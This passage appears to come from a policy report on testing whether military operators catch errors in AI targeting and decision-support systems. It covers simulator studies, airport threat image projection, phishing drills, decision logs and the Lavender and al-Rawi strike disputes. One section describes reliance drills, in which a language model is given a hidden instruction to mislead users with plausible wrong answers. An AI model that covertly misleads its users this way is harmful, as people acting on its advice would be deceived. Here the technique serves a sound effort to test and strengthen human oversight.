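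Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that soldiers treat a computer's recommendation as more authoritative than a person's. One commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They could well have, particularly since AI targeting is so controversial in Israel. Being watched would also affect answers about intelligence from people, but participants may feel more pressure to look careful when a machine is involved.

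### Labels on a camera feed

An Australian experiment tested a faster decision, whether to fire at a stranger. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse.

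The rules allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a rifle or other gun and posed a threat in some clips, and carried a camera or phone in others. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing in one set of clips and gender in the other. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those of Athena AI, a program that draws a box around an object and names it. Some of these labels were wrong.

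The labels made no detectable difference to how good the trainees' decisions were, whether the labels were correct or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they could see for themselves.

Testers compare people's decisions on clips that are identical except for the label. Unlike the aircraft experiment, this test doesn't ask for a first answer, so it suits a gunner whose first decision is often final.

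However, a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. The trainees made 972 decisions, or about 324 for each type of label if the researchers divided them evenly. If trainees got around 20% of the decisions wrong, chance could produce a difference of about 6 percentage points between two types of label. An AI that caused 3 extra mistakes per 100 decisions would matter a great deal in a war, but this experiment would probably not detect the effect.

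The trainees could also see the evidence themselves. A gunner who sees a camera in someone's hand doesn't need software to identify it. An analyst reading a ranked target list may have only a confidence score and a summary of intercepted calls, so it would be much harder for her to ignore the machine. Dobos and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find out when people take notice of such systems, instead of assuming that they always do. They don't claim that AI labels would have no effect in battle.

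### Do soldiers trust AI too much?

Shereshevsky argues that lawyers and ethicists repeat the warning about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although there is little evidence about how the bias affects decisions in war. He also thinks they overlook how reluctant people often are to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He is right that the evidence doesn't support a general claim that soldiers approve whatever an AI recommends without scrutiny. The cadets usually kept their correct answers, the Israeli personnel trusted people more than software, and the Australian trainees seem to have ignored the labels.

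But a force about to deploy a system needs to know how many of the system's errors will get past the operators, and none of these studies comes close to providing that number. Shereshevsky describes his work as a single study with clear limitations, and wants researchers to investigate the conditions in which people rely on AI more or less.

One of those conditions is how often the AI is wrong. In the aircraft experiment, the AI gave wrong advice about half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Participants didn't learn after each round whether the advice had been right, but in the easier rounds they could check it against the guide, and anyone who did would soon have become suspicious. Operators have much less reason to be suspicious of a fielded system that is right 95% or 99% of the time.

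Kahn and colleagues mention this problem, citing a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The West Point result may therefore underestimate how often the same cadets would follow a more reliable machine when it is wrong. But a more reliable machine would also make fewer mistakes, so the total number that get through might not rise.

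The sessions were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, which isn't long enough for boredom or habit to develop. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts finding 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finding 50 a day, to argue that AI could lead to far more destruction even if every target is lawful. That pace also matters for testing, because an officer who thinks hard about one simulated strike may not think as hard about the fiftieth that day.

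It is less clear how the lack of real consequences affects the results. Misidentifying an aircraft harmed no one, and cadets earned course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Real danger might make people check more carefully, but it might also leave them too stressed to check at all, or more eager to share the responsibility with a machine. A simulator can add noise, competing tasks and a commander demanding an answer, but participants still know that their decisions won't kill anyone.

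The West Point experiment couldn't test for errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raises no alarm, since every chance to revise an answer came with advice. This is a serious gap if operators expect software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, as staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. A test could cover it by showing an operator 20 aircraft, four of them behaving suspiciously, having the AI flag only three of the four, and seeing whether she finds the last one. Other operators should search the same display without AI, to show how many people would have missed it anyway.

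Asking soldiers what they think of AI isn't enough to establish how well they will judge its advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study what shapes US military personnel's trust in AI for strategic decisions. People in such an experiment respond to descriptions that vary in several features at once, so it can show which features of a system make soldiers say they trust it. This is useful to know before buying one. But the West Point cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians and more worried about its dangers, and it would have been hard to predict from these attitudes how often they would follow bad advice.

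Organisations can also cause over-reliance that a test of individuals won't detect. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, bad results can follow even if no operator is biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. A force could test crews under the procedures they will use in operations, with the officer who would normally approve their decisions present.

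The most useful improvement would be to make errors as rare in the simulator as they are in service, but this would make tests long. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an operator has to judge 400 of them to see 20 errors, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. If she catches 16 of the 20, her measured catch rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the same test would take more than 16 hours.

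Testing many people is a partial solution. Twenty operators who each meet 20 errors provide 400 chances to catch one, which is enough to estimate the unit's average detection rate to within about 4 percentage points if the operators are similar. A commander could then tell whether the team is ready for the system, but not which operators need help. Scoring individuals fairly requires many more errors per person. A few hours in a simulator can't provide that many unless errors are so common that operators start looking for them.

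## Planting known errors to see whether operators catch them

Operators in a simulator expect trouble, so their scores may overstate how well they check the AI's output on an ordinary working day. A force can test their everyday checking by planting errors. Testers put a mistake into the AI's output during normal work, see whether the operator notices, and remove it before anyone acts on it. They know this output is wrong, whereas they can rarely be sure whether a real recommendation is.

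### The reliance drill

Hunter and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2024, called a reliance drill. Testers first choose an error that is serious enough to matter but not so obvious that everyone sees it. They can then edit an output by hand or, if the software is a language model, give it a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Hunter and colleagues demonstrate the hidden instruction on GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, using a medical exam question about an unusual heart sound. The model usually answers correctly, but with the instruction it named the wrong heart condition and gave a short, plausible explanation.

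Next, testers assess the risk to decide where to run the drill. An unannounced drill during normal work is more realistic than one in a separate training system, but less safe. The choice depends on how sure testers are that they can stop the drill before the error does any damage, which is harder when decisions are fast or irreversible.

Testers then run the drill. In the paper's main example, doctors use a language model to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical mistake. A doctor who tries to send that draft fails the drill, but the email system stops the message from going out. Afterwards, the testers check whether the drill harmed anyone, and the organisation corrects any over-reliance it found, starting with a simple warning.

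Hunter and colleagues also sketch a military version, in which software combines satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance and alerts operators to threats. Some planted errors would be mild, such as giving slightly too much weight to a harmless signal, while others could be lethal if they were real. Operators would have to catch the errors by comparing the software's conclusions with the other data. Because of the danger, this version would run only in a training environment, with sessions long enough to require the same sustained attention as a real watch.

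Missing a planted error doesn't prove that an analyst relied too much on the AI, since she might have made the same mistake without it. But if 90% of analysts working without the AI identify a vehicle correctly, and only 60% of those working with it reject a false label planted on the same vehicle, the label is probably misleading some of them.

The paper proposed reliance drills but did not test them. It outlined a trial in which at least 150 or so medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors and be told whether they had caught them. The trial would test whether the third group followed bad advice less often afterwards, and whether it also started ignoring good advice. No trial of reliance drills seems to have been published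 since then, so the evidence has to come from similar practices elsewhere.

### Planted weapons at airports

The closest working example is threat image projection (TIP), which many airports use to test the officers who screen baggage. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitor radar.

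While a screener views X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. The planted item exists only on her screen, so missing it puts nobody in danger. If she presses a button to report a threat, a message immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

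*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the items in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at spotting planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would mean a chance of about 85% instead of 79%.

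The screener study is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill. But screeners caught a larger share of planted items than of real ones, so someone who catches 90% of planted weapons will probably catch fewer than 90% of real weapons. A similar score for military operators would be more useful for comparing crews, or the same crew at different times, than for predicting how many real errors they will miss. Screeners also do the searching themselves rather than check a machine's conclusions, so the study doesn't directly show that planted errors can measure reliance on AI.

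Some planted images look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After adjusting for the number of missed images in the sample, it found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For example, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, or it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Only 8% of the images of packed bags had either problem. Most of the images with problems came from projecting weapons onto loose items in trays.

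Screeners may also come to recognise the images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over four years to more than 90%. The screeners could have become more skilful or just more familiar with the guns in the images, and the data can't show which. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for years.

The system also didn't provide a usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the records didn't separate these rejections from mistaken reports of weapons. A screener who reported a threat in every bag would have scored perfectly.

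### Why people miss rare errors

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can change how well people check for them. In laboratory searches, people may miss 10% of targets when targets are common and 30% to 40% when they are rare, even though the rare targets are no harder to see.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things (d′) didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the overall effect, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

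If checking an AI's output works the same way, operators will miss a larger share of its errors as the AI gets better.

Adding targets can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays containing a T among 250 ordinary ones, and showed students where the T was after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

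But planting targets mostly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. In a later experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. Eye tracking in another of the experiments showed that people had started looking at shapes similar to the letter that appeared most often.

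Military drills have a serious limitation: practice with planted errors may not help operators catch other kinds. If testers mostly plant wrong vehicle labels, analysts may get better at catching those, and so raise their drill scores, without getting better at noticing that a satellite image is five years old.

Planted targets can also make people report targets that aren't there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether planted cases could replace Australia's practice of having two people read each breast scan. Participants searched simplified images for simulated tumours. Planting extra tumours, which participants were told about, raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Planting led to more detected targets than double reading but also more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in d′. Only 13 people tried both methods as first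 readers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

A force should give operators immediate feedback on planted errors, but avoid congratulating them every time they accept a correct output. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on planted targets, while Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image made people even more reluctant to report rare targets. The two are consistent because, when targets are rare, feedback after every image mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on planted errors reminds people that errors exist.

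### What fake phishing emails teach

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate scams that trick people into opening a dangerous file or giving away a password. Anyone who falls for one usually gets a short lesson on the spot. Hunter and colleagues describe reliance drills as a generalisation of these tests.

Fake phishing emails are a reasonable way to measure how many people click, but the lessons given to those who do don't seem to teach much. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who received these lessons didn't become more resistant, and the lessons could even make them more likely to fall for another fake email.

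In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which they sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They concluded that training had limited value. The average improvement was 1.7%, according to SC Media's *Black Hat*. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, but few people completed one, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

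Other results are more encouraging. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an experiment with 355 university students and staff in which mindfulness training worked better than more training in rules. But *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes the research on lessons given after a mistake as contradictory, and notes that most participants in some successful studies hadn't read the material. Something else probably helped them, perhaps just being tested.

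Drills could work better for military operators than for nurses, because catching the AI's mistakes is part of an operator's job, while spotting scams distracts nurses from theirs. But a force should treat drills mainly as a way to measure performance until it has evidence that they also improve performance. It could get that evidence by giving drills to a random half of its crews and then testing all the crews on unfamiliar errors.

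Lain and colleagues found that warnings on suspicious emails were effective and that employees' reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. The equivalents for military AI might be a display that clearly marks old intelligence and an easy way for operators to report any output that looks wrong, either of which could do more good than planting errors to catch operators out.

### Designing a drill

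Testers need errors of varying difficulty, because they can't tell good operators from bad ones using an error that everyone catches or everyone misses. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. A military tester could start with mistakes the AI has made in the past and confirm that a careful operator can catch each one from the evidence on screen. Testers should also plant some omissions, for example by removing a correct warning that an image is out of date.

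Planted errors should also look like real ones. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) sets out a way for American aviation officials to check this by comparing screeners' performance on planted images with their performance on real threats. A force could likewise compare operators' performance on planted errors with their performance on real past ones.

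Testers can also plant a complete case instead of altering a live one. Some airport systems insert a stored image of a whole bag with a weapon inside. Staff can inspect these images beforehand and discard the unconvincing ones. They can also insert images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. To test an analyst, testers might change one detail in an old target file and mix that file with unaltered ones whose answers they already know.

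How often to plant errors depends partly on how often the AI makes its own. If the AI is wrong 50 times in 1,000 outputs, one planted error hardly changes the operator's job. But if it is wrong only once in 1,000, planting errors in about 3% of outputs, as the European airport did with bags, would raise the number she meets from one to about 31. Her score would probably be much better than it would be without the drills.

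Operators should know that drills exist but not when they will happen. Airport screeners know that planted images measure their performance. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because they believed a real clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. A secret military programme probably wouldn't stay secret after the first drill, and operators who discovered it might start to doubt everything on their screens. Telling operators about the drills may make them more attentive, and that benefit lasts if the drills are permanent.

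The most important safeguard is a tag on each planted error that the software can read but the operator cannot see. A separate register would hold the tag, the correct output and the name of the person who authorised the drill. If the operator approves the planted error, the software would block the approval, display a notice that it was a drill and restore the correct output. If she rejects it, the software would also restore the correct output for her to judge, as a baggage screener judges the real bag after a drill. If she does nothing, the software would withdraw the error after a set time. If the software loses contact with the register, it should stop planting errors.

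If an operator reads a planted target aloud over the radio or types it into a report, the tag is lost. The false report about the Chinese ship spread in a similar way. Testers should therefore plant errors only where they can stop the information from leaving the operator's screen, and someone who knows about the drill should be watching.

Someone must also be able to stop the drills. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly time them to avoid emergencies, and that some doctors could suspend them whenever the risk seemed too high. The military equivalent would be the officer in charge of the watch, who should be able to suspend drills immediately without justifying it first. The force should log every suspension, because a crew that dislikes drills could claim that every shift is too busy. Even if every suspension were honest, the scores would come mostly from quiet periods,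 so simulators would still be needed to test crews under pressure.

It is better for someone outside a unit to write its planted errors, since the unit might choose easy ones. In British aviation security, the defence company QinetiQ creates the items for planted images and reviews the images for the aviation regulator and the transport department, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Someone must also collect the results. The US Congress's audit office found that some American airports weren't sending all of their results to the national database as required, partly because of incompatible software (GAO, 2016). The government has since acted on the office's recommendation to fix this.

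### How many planted errors a score needs

If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is roughly 56% to 94%. She would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more if her true rate were 56%, and about a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or fewer if it were 94%.

Even excellent operators can score badly on a test with only 20 planted errors. Among 100 operators who each catch 95% of errors in the long run, one or two would probably score 80% or lower by chance.

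A commander may want to show that an operator misses fewer than 5% of errors. If the operator's true miss rate were exactly 5%, her chance of catching *n* errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when *n* is 59, so she must catch 59 errors without a miss to show with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 5%. If testers plant one error per 1,000 outputs and she checks 200 outputs a shift, she will see one planted error every five shifts on average. Seeing 59 would take about 295 shifts, or more than a year of five-day weeks.

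| Miss rate to rule out | Catches needed without a miss | Shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 70 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 145 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 295 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 1,495 |

Many good operators would fail such a test. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. Allowing one miss would make the test easier to pass, but it would then need 93 planted errors and 465 shifts. By then the operator may have improved or changed jobs, and the force may have replaced the software.

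Pooling results from a crew is much faster. Twenty operators would together meet 59 planted errors in about 15 shifts each. If they caught all of them, the commander could be fairly confident that the crew as a whole misses fewer than 5%. But a crew could easily get a good score with a weak operator in it, because each operator would have met only about three planted errors, and someone who misses 20% of errors has a 51% chance of catching three in a row.

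A simulator can present errors more often. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an operator will see 59 errors in 1,180 outputs, or about six shifts' work. But she may be better at catching common errors than rare ones, so the result wouldn't prove that she misses fewer than 5% of errors in service.

Airports have far more data than most military units could collect, but they still have trouble comparing individual screeners. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for one person.

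Reliability depends on the number of planted images. If one set of images gives a reliability of *r*, a set *k* times as large gives:

*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Quadrupling the number of images raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.9. In the first half-year, the airport needed 93 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7 and 357 to reach 0.9. By the last half-year, when average scores were higher and screeners differed less, it needed 189 to reach 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, and no screener had seen 728. At one planted error every five shifts, a military operator would need 465 shifts to see even 93 of them.

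Most forces can use live drills to see how a crew is doing, but not to rank its members. An operator who misses two planted errors in a row may need help, and her supervisor can reasonably talk to her, but two errors are too few to justify recording her catch rate as zero.

### How drills can go wrong

Operators may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at catching real ones. In Hunter and colleagues' example, a hidden instruction asked the language model for a very short explanation. An analyst who saw several planted errors with short explanations could start distrusting short answers and trusting long ones. Testers can check for this by comparing how often operators catch planted errors with how often they catch real errors that come to light later. If a crew catches 95% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, it has probably learned to recognise the planted ones.

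Drills may also make operators too suspicious. Operator B in the earlier scoring example caught 30 of 50 errors and wrongly rejected 19 correct outputs. If drills lower his threshold for rejection until he catches 75% of errors, without improving his d′, he will catch 7 or 8 more errors but wrongly reject about 30 more correct outputs. A force that records only how many planted errors operators catch would see the improvement but not the additional wrong rejections.

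Mistaking a real error for a drill is more dangerous. Suppose the software labels an airliner as hostile and the operator thinks the testers planted the error. She might reject the label without telling anyone, so the fault would remain for the next crew. Or she might wait for a message that it was a drill and, when none appears, conclude that the label must be right. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where screeners who have only seen planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted.

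The best protection against operators dismissing real errors as drills is to require the same response to every suspected error. The operator shouldn't have a button for reporting a drill. She should reject the output and give her reason before the software reveals whether the error was planted. If it wasn't, a second person should investigate. Airports also use covert tests with real items, partly because these remind screeners that a threat may be real. An air-defence unit could similarly have a friendly aircraft fly an unusual route during an exercise.

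Being tricked at work is unpleasant, even for people who understand the purpose. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious, and recommend monitoring morale and talking to people after each drill. They also worry that some would avoid the drills by using AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. In an intelligence unit, an analyst might put classified material into a public chatbot, where nobody would be checking the analyst or the chatbot.

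## Reading the records of real decisions

A force can study decisions that operators have already made, if the software recorded them in enough detail. Unlike drills and simulators, this doesn't require anyone to set up a test. It takes none of the operators' time and covers every shift, including the busy ones when an officer would suspend drills. The main difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which outputs were wrong.

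### What to log

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs that make the outputs of decision-support systems auditable, and to name one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target. To study operators, a force would need at least six records for each output:

| Record | What it can indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | What the operator had to judge | She may not have read all of it |
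| Stated confidence | Whether she checks less when the software reports high confidence | Outputs marked "90%" may not be right 90% of the time |
| Evidence opened | Whether she could have checked the output | She may have opened a file without reading it, or known its contents already |
| Time to decision | Whether she had time to check | Easy cases are quick, and a long delay may be a phone call |
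| Action taken | How often she approves and rejects | It doesn't show whether she was right |
| Later corrections | Some of the errors she missed | People only correct the errors they find |

The log should hold a copy of what was on the screen, along with the software's version and settings. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa told the September 2026 hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system produced a recommendation. A saved copy establishes what the operator saw, though it doesn't solve that problem.

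### Approval rates and decision times

Suppose two operators each approve 980 of 1,000 outputs. The first operator's software makes 10 errors, and she rejects all of them along with 10 correct outputs. The second operator's software makes 100 errors, and he rejects 20 outputs at random, including 2 errors on average. Both have a 98% approval rate, but he approves about 98 errors and she approves none.

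The override rate, which is the share of outputs that an operator rejects, is just as ambiguous. It becomes useful once the force knows how often the machine is wrong, because it then sets a ceiling on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ machine's error rate

If the machine is wrong 10% of the time and an operator rejects 2% of its outputs, she caught at most 20% of the errors, and she may have caught none if all her rejections were mistaken. If she rejects 10% or more, her rejection rate no longer limits how many of the errors she could have caught.

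An operator's override rate has to be compared with the software's error rate in the conditions where she was working. Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, which tracks civilian harm. If that means at least 70% of its identifications there are wrong, an operator who rejects 10% of them catches at most one error in seven. Where the software is wrong 5% of the time, the same override rate could be more than enough to catch every error.

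Decision times are easy to misread too. An operator may approve a target in 20 seconds because the photograph plainly shows a rocket launcher, or because she spent an hour studying the site that morning. Her decision time is easier to interpret when compared with the time the work requires. If the only evidence is a four-minute video that she hadn't opened before, a 20-second approval means that she didn't watch all of it.

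An average review time can hide rushed approvals. If an analyst approves 20 targets in 20 seconds each and spends five hours on another, her average is nearly 15 minutes. A force should look at how many approvals were too quick for the evidence involved.

### Why wrong rejections stay hidden

If an operator approves a strike on a school, there is a fair chance someone will find out. If she rejects a strike on a real weapons store, nothing happens, and usually nobody checks whether she was right. The records will therefore show some of her missed errors but hardly any of her false rejections.

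Records of real decisions can distort a commander's view in either direction. If he looks only at known mistakes, he will see bad approvals and may push operators to reject more. A commander who is short of targets may instead treat every rejection as a loss, because he can't tell which rejections prevented a strike on the wrong building.

The force may not check its approvals properly either. At the same hearing, Steven Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for after-action reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets.

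### Reviewing a random sample

A blind second review is a partial remedy. A reviewer judges a case from the same evidence, without seeing the AI's answer or the first operator's decision. Someone else chooses the cases at random, so the review isn't limited to cases that ended badly.

Suppose a unit's operators have approved 9,800 outputs and rejected 200. A random sample of 400 from all 10,000 would contain only about 8 rejections, so it is better to sample the two groups separately. Here the reviewers take 400 approvals and all of the rejections:

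| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Total outputs | 9,800 | 200 |
| Outputs reviewed | 400 | 200 |
| Reviewers judge the AI wrong | 12 (3%) | 150 |
| Estimated AI errors in the whole group | 294 | 150 |

The operators caught 150 errors and missed an estimated 294, so their catch rate is about 34% (150 ÷ 444). The review also revealed 50 false rejections. Because the estimate of missed errors is based on only 12 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 23% and 50%. Even with this wide range, the commander can conclude that the operators miss at least half of the errors. Where time allows, the review should happen before anyone acts on the outputs, so that reviewers can also stop some of the errors.

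Even a low rate of reviewer mistakes can distort the estimated catch rate. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the correct approvals as errors, they would report about 16 errors in the sample instead of 12, and the estimated catch rate would fall to about 28%. A second reviewer could recheck every case the first marks as an error.

A second review won't reveal errors in the evidence. A reviewer who saw only the old database entry for the school in Minab would probably have agreed that the site was military. The other partial remedy is to audit the decision later against independent intelligence, such as new photographs, captured documents or a source that neither the software nor the operator had used.

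Auditors should choose the cases before looking for new intelligence about them. If they start with intelligence that has already arrived, they will mostly audit places the force was already watching. They also won't be able to resolve every case. If they find 12 errors among the 400 approvals but can't settle another 40, the sample contains between 12 and 52 errors, and the catch rate could be from 11% to 34% before allowing for chance. Leaving out the 40 cases would make the result look much more certain than it is.

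### The dispute over Lavender

According to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, 2026), Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, and the military can set a threshold above which people become targets.

The best-known claim about Lavender's operators comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. According to the investigation, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

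This was one officer's account of his own work, and it didn't cover the whole process. In a fuller quotation in Common Dreams, the officer, called B., says permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so the 20 seconds were for confirming the target's identity.

B.'s choice of check is more worrying than how quickly he did it. He checked that the target was male, but he said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. His check couldn't have caught those errors even if he had spent five minutes on it.

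Israel's military, the IDF, told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. According to a longer IDF account (2024, updated October 2026), an analyst identifies a target, an intelligence officer approves it and a commander decides whether to strike, and Lavender can't be the sole basis for identifying anyone. Both statements describe what the rules require, without giving review times or rejection rates, so they could be accurate even if B. was telling the truth about what he did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, also found the two sides' accounts at least partly compatible.

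The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems and reported that vetting a target from Lavender or Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B. described. But two of the Post's sources said the army had relaxed a rule at the start of the war, so that analysts needed only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people with no corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male, as B. had also said.

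Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation to support their doubts about the early reports, but it supports B.'s account as much as it undermines it. Most plausibly, checks varied a great deal between units and from week to week. Some were probably as short as B. said, but nobody outside the military knows how many. The general claim still appears in Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), which refers to targets that officers can approve in seconds.

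As with the strikes on Iran, public totals can't settle the question. Ben Daniel cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or one every 3.4 minutes. But the Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre, and if each worked eight hours a day, they had 5.6 hours of staff time per target.

A decision log could have shown how the army checked its targets. According to the Post, an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, so the software could have recorded whether she did. For each person, the log would also need to include the score, the threshold in force, any corroborating source, and separate times for the identity check, the officer's approval and the examination of collateral damage. Investigators could then count how many identity checks took less than a minute in each week of the war, and how many people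 the army attacked without corroboration.

The number of names analysts rejected would also help show how well they caught Lavender's errors. Sources told Ynet that the intelligence unit put Lavender's accuracy at 90% after checking a random sample of its predictions, but that check didn't test the analysts. Abraham reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of them would be errors. If analysts had rejected 370 names, they would have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

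Even this calculation depends on how the army defined an error. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) mentions reports that the training data loosely counted civil defence workers as Hamas. If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have marked some civilians as correct predictions. The error rate may also have risen whenever the army lowered the threshold, since that would add people with weaker links to known militants.

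### Strikes with no record of AI use

A force can't study how operators respond to AI unless it knows which decisions involved AI. The United States has had trouble establishing this for at least one strike.

According to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in February 2024 that machine learning had helped narrow the targets for more than 85 American air strikes on 2 February. One strike that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

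Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second reply weakens the first, because the military had little basis for ruling out AI if it couldn't tell whether Moore had described this strike.

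The reply that Airwars quotes was about a single strike. Airwars itself opens by applying it more broadly, to "specific airstrikes", and Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, applies it to AI-enabled strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The reply also doesn't prove that no record exists, since the spokesperson may not have had access to the right files.

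Other evidence suggests a wider gap, though. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, says the assessments haven't examined the technology used to select targets. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI involvement to the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties, which doesn't currently have to include it. Military Times also reported that an inspector general's review in May found that the Pentagon's platform for managing data on civilian harm was no longer funded.

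AI-generated intelligence can be labelled. According to Airwars, the American agency that handles satellite imagery created a standard disclosure for its AI-generated products. But a label only helps if it stays attached as the intelligence moves up the chain of command. The Post reported that senior commanders in Israel didn't learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, and a former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew.

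A force could avoid this by giving every AI output a reference number and requiring staff to copy the number into each report, target file and strike record that uses the output. After a strike like the one that killed al-Rawi, investigators could look up what the software had recommended, who approved it and which evidence that person had opened.

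## Which military applications tolerate monitoring of operators

Almost any military job done on a computer can be logged without disturbing the operator. Very few can tolerate errors planted to test the operator. For example, nobody should plant a false missile launch in a nuclear command post. A force therefore has to decide which methods it can use for each application.

### Seven questions about the work

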